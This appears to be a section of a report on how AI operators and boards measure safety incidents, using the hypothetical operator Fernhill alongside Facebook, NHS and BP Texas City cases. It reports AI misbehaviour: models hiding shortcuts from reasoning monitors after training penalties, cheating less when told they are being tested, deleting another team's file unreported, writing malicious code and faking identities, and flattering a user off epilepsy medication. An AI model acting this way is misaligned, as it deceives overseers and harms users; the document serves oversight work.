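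Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same amount, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The size of the effect in a full-size training run is unknown.

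An operator that counted words related to shortcuts would have reported a 61% improvement while shortcuts were apparently becoming more common. This matters for incident rates because some monitors, including the one OpenAI uses for coding agents, rely on the model's reasoning. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Fernhill's best defence is to keep a second grader that isn't used in training, and to have people remeasure both graders' recall after every training run. The second grader will also become less reliable if staff use its scores to choose between many candidate models, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

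A model might also behave differently when it can tell that someone is measuring it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of training against imperfect measures, did not expect its models to be powerful enough to manipulate the measure actively, but warned that later ones might be. In November 2026, peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

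This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line might simply have acted as a reminder not to cheat. Either way, an operator can't assume that a low cheating rate in a labelled test will hold in production traffic.

### Facebook's proactive rate

A platform can report a high proactive rate for hate speech while failing to remove much of it, because the rate covers only the posts it removed. By 2021, Facebook was finding more than 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. That October, the Wall Street Journal published internal estimates that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3–5% of the views of hate speech on the platform.

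Both figures can be right. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, 39 of which it found itself. The proactive rate is 97.5%, although 960 posts are still up. If Facebook had made reporting so tedious that nobody reported the fortieth post, the rate would have been 100% and 961 posts would still be up.

According to the Wall Street Journal, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in 2019 and made changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its automated systems look more successful than they were. Saving money on reviewers is an ordinary business reason for such cuts, so the inflated results may be closer to an unintended side effect than to manipulation.

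Facebook replied that the internal estimates covered only automated removals and left out other steps, such as showing a post to fewer people. It pointed instead to prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in nine months to about 5 in every 10,000. Prevalence is the better measure of what users saw, because an operator can't improve it by discouraging complaints, but it still depends on the company's own policy, sample and reviewers.

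### England's four-hour target

Targets can also improve what they measure. Some of the best evidence comes from a hospital target that critics said encouraged gaming. From 2004, emergency departments in England had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. Managers risked losing their jobs over poor results, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from NBER, an American economics research organisation.

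*Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* lists "gaming", "cheating" and unreliable data among critics' complaints. It also cites a study in which emergency staff lost practice at skills such as complex stitching because they referred patients who needed them to other specialists. Critics also accused hospitals of leaving patients in ambulances outside busy departments, which is similar to an AI operator putting off confirming an incident.

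Waits nevertheless fell. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* notes that studies agree on this but disagree about whether patients' health improved. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) provides the most striking evidence that it did. It uses bunching, the surplus of patients who leave just before the limit, to estimate what would have happened without the target. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14%.

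The effect on deaths within a year was proportionally smaller. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the death rate among affected patients fell by 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 8.7%. Because the target affected so many people, this implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. Each year of healthy life gained cost between £20,000 and £30,000, broadly what the health service accepts for other treatments.

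In a 2018 version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues concluded that the target had distorted medical decisions and that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had probably saved the lives. The second conclusion is less certain. Mortality fell more in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but the researchers caution in their summary on the economics site VoxEU that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

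If they are right, the four-hour target worked because its measure was close to its goal. Faster treatment helps a sick patient even if the hospital hurries only to protect its figures, whereas nobody benefits when an operator moves an incident from level 3 to level 2. Fernhill would do better to target the number of bad replies that reach users before mitigation, which is hard to reduce honestly without helping someone. Fernhill would also need a check that doesn't affect the bonus. For the four-hour target, that check was mortality, which hospitals couldn't improve by recording a different departure time.

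A target also needs to be achievable. The government lowered the four-hour target to 95% in 2010. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that England as a whole had not met the lower target since July 2015, after annual attendances rose from 21.5 million in 2011/12 to 22.9 million in 2015/16. If Fernhill gave its reviewers a daily quota of more flags than they had time to read properly, the easiest way to meet it would be to dismiss some unread.

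## How accurate figures mislead governance boards

Directors can draw the wrong conclusion from incident figures even when the figures are correctly calculated and nobody has manipulated them. Boards meet a few times a year, and directors often have only a page or two from which to judge whether the company is getting safer.

### What boards receive

AI companies publish little about the incident figures they give their boards. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee would be briefed on safety evaluations for major releases and could delay a release. Such evaluations mostly test new models, so directors can't learn from them what happened to users after release. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice assign oversight of risk to a body such as a board committee, but they choose which incident figures it sees.

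*Safety in the Boardroom* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2025), a workplace safety guide for directors, advises boards to ask for several complementary measures: how much safety work staff do, whether safeguards are working now, and how many people got hurt. Fernhill's equivalents could be the number of outputs it grades, the share of replies its filter checked, and its incident count. The guide also warns that tying employees' incentives to injury counts leads to underreporting. One question it suggests for directors is how the company knows where its gravest risks are when no incidents are happening.

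### A falling rate and a rising count

Suppose an operator grows quickly over a year:

| Quarter | Outputs | Violating outputs per million | Violating outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 |
| Last | 1 billion | 5 | 5,000 |

If an operator halves its rate of violating outputs from 10 to 5 per million while quarterly volume grows from 100 million to 1 billion outputs, the number of violating outputs rises from 1,000 to 5,000. A board that sees only the rate could conclude that safety has doubled. If one violating output in 500 puts somebody in hospital, admissions rise from 2 to 10 a quarter. To keep the count at 1,000, the operator would have to cut its rate to 1 per million.

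The rate is more useful for choosing between two models, while the count is more useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire or judging whether safety work is keeping up with the company's growth. But a rising count doesn't prove that the service does more harm overall, because some of the new users might otherwise have taken worse advice elsewhere, and incident figures don't measure that.

### Changes that are only chance

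Fernhill has about five incidents a quarter. Even if the underlying frequency never changes, the count will differ by three or more from one quarter to the next about 42% of the time. A rise from five to eight would appear on a slide as "incidents up 60%", and directors would want an explanation.

Suppose Fernhill has an unlucky quarter with nine incidents and the board orders extra staff training. If the underlying average is still five, the next quarter has a 93% chance of having fewer incidents even if the training achieves nothing. The directors will probably credit the training for a drop that is only regression to the mean. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell describe companies that similarly adjust their safety work in response to routine ups and downs in injury rates.

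A long list of indicators makes false alarms more likely. If a board follows 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter when nothing has changed.

Directors could also err in the other direction by dismissing every change as noise. Suppose the true rate is five incidents a quarter and they react only to ten or more, which chance alone would produce about once in eight years. If the true rate doubled to ten, they would still have a 46% chance of missing the change in any one quarter. Directors can't quickly tell from small counts whether the rate has changed, so they need other evidence, such as what the incidents had in common.

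### Green averages over a red subgroup

Many board reports use traffic lights. Suppose Fernhill's light is green while the violation rate is below 25 per million:

| Users | Outputs a month | Violating outputs | Per million | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 10 million | 5,000 | 500 | Red |
| Everyone else | 990 million | 15,000 | 15 | Green |
| Total | 1 billion | 20,000 | 20 | Green |

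The incident rate for teenagers is 20 times the limit, but they receive only 1% of the outputs, so the overall rate is still below the limit. Even if the teenagers' rate doubled to 1,000 per million, the overall rate would only just reach the limit of 25 per million.

Fernhill could show the figure for its worst group next to the average. It should choose the groups in advance, because if it searches through 50 of them, the worst will look bad partly by chance.

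### When nothing terrible has happened

A board may hear that the company has had no catastrophic incident in three years. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because twelve quarters without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 22% a quarter.

Suppose the directors start out thinking the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After three years without one, they should still give the 10% figure a probability of about 43%, down from 50%. This calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same throughout. An operator that has replaced its model several times in those three years has much less evidence about the current one.

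### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In 2004, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for oil refineries. It also had three major accidents that year, two of which killed three people in total, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster*. According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years.

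The Baker Panel, an outside inquiry that BP set up, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents. Explosions come from leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, and are so rare that they don't affect the injury rate in a normal year, even if a company manages the risk badly.

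BP had more relevant figures. Texas City recorded 399 losses of containment (escapes of oil or gas from a pipe or tank) in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52% in two years. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, because BP told a board committee in 2003 that it would start monitoring this measure.

BP also reported a reassuring fall in overdue equipment inspections at Texas City, from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004. But the refinery didn't count overdue inspections of whole piping systems, and an internal audit in 2004 still found vessels, tanks and relief valves overdue for inspection. A director who asked for a better measure than injuries and received this one could have been misled again.

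BP also merged the refineries' figures before they reached the division above, so managers there could no longer see each refinery separately. In 2005, the small Toledo refinery had 99 losses of containment, while the Carson, Cherry Point and Whiting refineries each had 17 or fewer.

BP's report to the board committee for 2005, dated 16 months after the Texas City refinery explosion, tracked six things: deaths, two injury rates, uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gas emissions and fines. The Baker Panel regarded these as mainly injury and environmental measures.

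The panel didn't investigate what caused the explosion, and it believed that other companies also relied too heavily on injury rates. Its findings show that an excellent injury rate can coexist with serious neglect of larger dangers, but not that the rate caused the neglect. The US Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the explosion, reached a similar view of BP's priorities. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* describes oversight that focused primarily on personal safety, with very little emphasis on preventing catastrophes.

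Fernhill could make the same mistake with its violation rate. A fall in flattery and rude replies is weak evidence of whether an agent could break into another company's systems or a thief could copy the model's weights. Those dangers have different causes and safeguards, so the board needs figures on those safeguards.

### How random is an injury rate?

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the standard American injury rate per 200,000 hours worked. They fitted models to 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and tested how well past rates predicted later ones. Their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they called the rate 96–98% random. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

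In one example, a company has one injury in 200,000 hours of work, which gives a rate of 1.0 with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the rate doubles, but the difference isn't statistically significant. To report a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, which is what 150,000 full-time staff work in a year.

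The fewer incidents an operator has, the larger the share of the variation that is due to chance. Suppose improvements and lapses at Fernhill move its expected number of incidents between 4.5 and 5.5 a quarter, with equal time at each. The variance from these real changes is 0.25. For rare independent events, the variance from chance equals the average count, which is 5, so chance accounts for 5 ÷ 5.25, or 95%, of the variation. If an operator had 100 times as many incidents, its expected number would move between 450 and 550. The variance would then be 2,500 from real changes and 500 from chance, so only 17% of the variation would be random. Fernhill's incident count is therefore a poor basis for a manager's bonus, although its count of violating outputs could be a good basis if it graded enough outputs.

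Hallowell and colleagues report a total of 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right, because the ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time staff between them. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and concluded that lowering the rate is no substitute for preventing deaths. That advice is sensible, but deaths are so rare that ten companies' records could easily miss a real association. Yorio and Moore did find a link between minor incidents and deaths.

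### Comparing operators

Suppose Fernhill and Oakmere each have 50 faults in a year. Fernhill learns of 20 and opens an incident for each. Oakmere learns of 10 and merges them in pairs, so it reports five. A director who compared the two counts would think Oakmere was four times as safe.

Rates of violating outputs have the same problem, because operators differ in their policies, graders and users. Outside groups can avoid much of it by giving different operators' models the same tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another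 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| | An operator's own violation rate | Gray Swan's cheating test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Real users' messages, which differ between operators | The same 25 scenarios for every model |
| What counts | Replies that break the operator's policy | Cheating, as Gray Swan defines it |
| Who measures | The operator | An outside company |
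| What it estimates | How often users received a bad reply | How models compare on these tasks |
| What it leaves out | How other operators would do with the same users | Most real requests, and the operator's own staff and procedures |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are averages over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain the whole gap between Astra and Fable, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

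Another test shared across developers put them in a different order. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), gives the results of the institute's cybersecurity tests that July. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. The tasks were different and the models older, so the two sets of results don't conflict. A director shouldn't treat either set as a ranking of companies. Small gaps within one test may also be due to chance. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five if the runs were independent.

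It is unclear how much everyday cheating reveals about graver risks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it is a warning for higher-stakes settings. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) offers some support, mentioning Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high cheating score is a good reason to worry about a model, but Texas City suggests that a low one is only weak evidence that the model won't do something catastrophic.

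### A one-page board report

Fernhill could fit its report for January to March 2026 on one page. Brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating outputs | 60,000 (54,000 to 66,000) | 55,000 (50,000 to 60,000) | Use grew by 20% |
| Violating outputs per million | 20 (18 to 22) | 22 (20 to 24) | The fall could be chance |
| Worst group, users under 18, per million | 500 (475 to 525) | Not measured | The limit is 25 |
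| Incidents | 5 | 8 | The fall could be chance |
| Actual harm in those incidents | 3 minor or none, 2 unknown | 1 serious, 7 minor or none | No deaths known |
| Planted faults that monitoring found | 30 of 50 (45% to 74%) | 26 of 50 (37% to 66%) | Monitoring probably misses many real faults |
| Start of fault to first signal | Median 5 days, longest at least 30 | Median 4 days, longest 16 | One start date is unknown |
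| Notification to recovery | Median 51 hours, one case open after 26 days | Median 40 hours, longest 9 days | The open case is wrong advice on tenants' rights |
| Near misses | 2 | 1 | A pharmacist caught a wrong dose, and a bank stopped a payment that an agent had no permission to make |
| Replies the filter didn't check | 6 million | 1 million | The filter failed on 14 February |
| Changes of definition | Wider medical rule from 1 February | None | The old rule would give 19 per million |

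The first two rows should appear together because the rate fell while the number of bad replies probably rose. Fernhill will learn of more incidents that happened this quarter, so the next report should reprint these figures with corrections.

A table can't show how bad the worst case was. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that the AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of an invented cybersecurity exercise. A director would learn less from that count than from reading that one agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to trick a person into approving it.

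Fernhill's page should therefore end with a short account of its gravest incident:

> On 2 March, an update made the model praise risky decisions. It did so in several hundred replies, including one that congratulated a woman on deciding to stop taking her epilepsy tablets. The grader flagged that reply early on Saturday 7 March, but nobody read the flag until Monday. Staff added a temporary instruction on Tuesday and had returned all users to the previous model by noon on Wednesday. A corrected update followed on 2 April. Fernhill doesn't know whether anyone came to harm. Flags still go unread at weekends, and management asks the board to pay for two more reviewers.

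### Do boards need fewer numbers?

Eleven rows may be too many for a board with an hour to spend on safety. Directors who have followed a single figure for ten years know what is normal, and they can compare it with other companies' figures if everyone uses the same definition. Construction Management's *Have we been measuring safety all wrong* quotes an acknowledgement that no other safety measure is as standardised or widespread as the injury rate. A longer list produces more false alarms and gives managers more chances to talk about whichever figure looks best.

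BP's board committee had only six measures in the 2005 report, so the list wasn't too long. If it had been cut to one measure, that measure would probably have been an injury rate. AI operators don't yet have a standard measure, so reporting a single number would lose detail without making companies comparable.

In a short meeting, Fernhill's directors could spend most of their time on the most serious incident and the teenagers' rate, and just check the other rows for clear changes. They still need to see every row, because managers who could drop rows each quarter could leave out the bad ones.

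### The case for independent audit

A board gets nearly all its figures from the managers it is supposed to oversee. BP's data for its Cherry Point refinery showed no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004 and five in 2005. Consultants working for the Baker Panel found several vessels and many piping inspections overdue, and the panel questioned whether the data were valid. The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years.

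Outsiders can also find incidents that an operator hasn't published. METR's log, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of AI models. In the whole log, 25 incidents involved both overreach and deception by an agent, but the agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 25 if somebody had applied it. This is useful for a board to know, but a count of incidents wouldn't show it.

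An auditor who reads users' conversations creates a privacy risk, and one who depends on the operator for future work may hesitate to criticise it. Few people outside the large AI companies know enough about their systems to audit them well. An auditor with a narrow brief could also make matters worse by certifying that an irrelevant figure is accurate, as could have happened with BP's injury rate in 2004.

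The auditor's brief should therefore cover what the figures leave out as well as whether they are correct. The board also needs someone who can understand the auditor's findings. The CSB called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in preventing major accidents, and Fernhill could appoint one with expertise in AI safety.

An auditor could do a basic check in about three weeks by regrading 2,000 of Fernhill's flags and regrouping a sample of its incidents. Planting faults to estimate how many incidents Fernhill misses would take longer. Fernhill's managers should see the results at the same time as the board, so that they can correct mistakes but can't rewrite the findings first.
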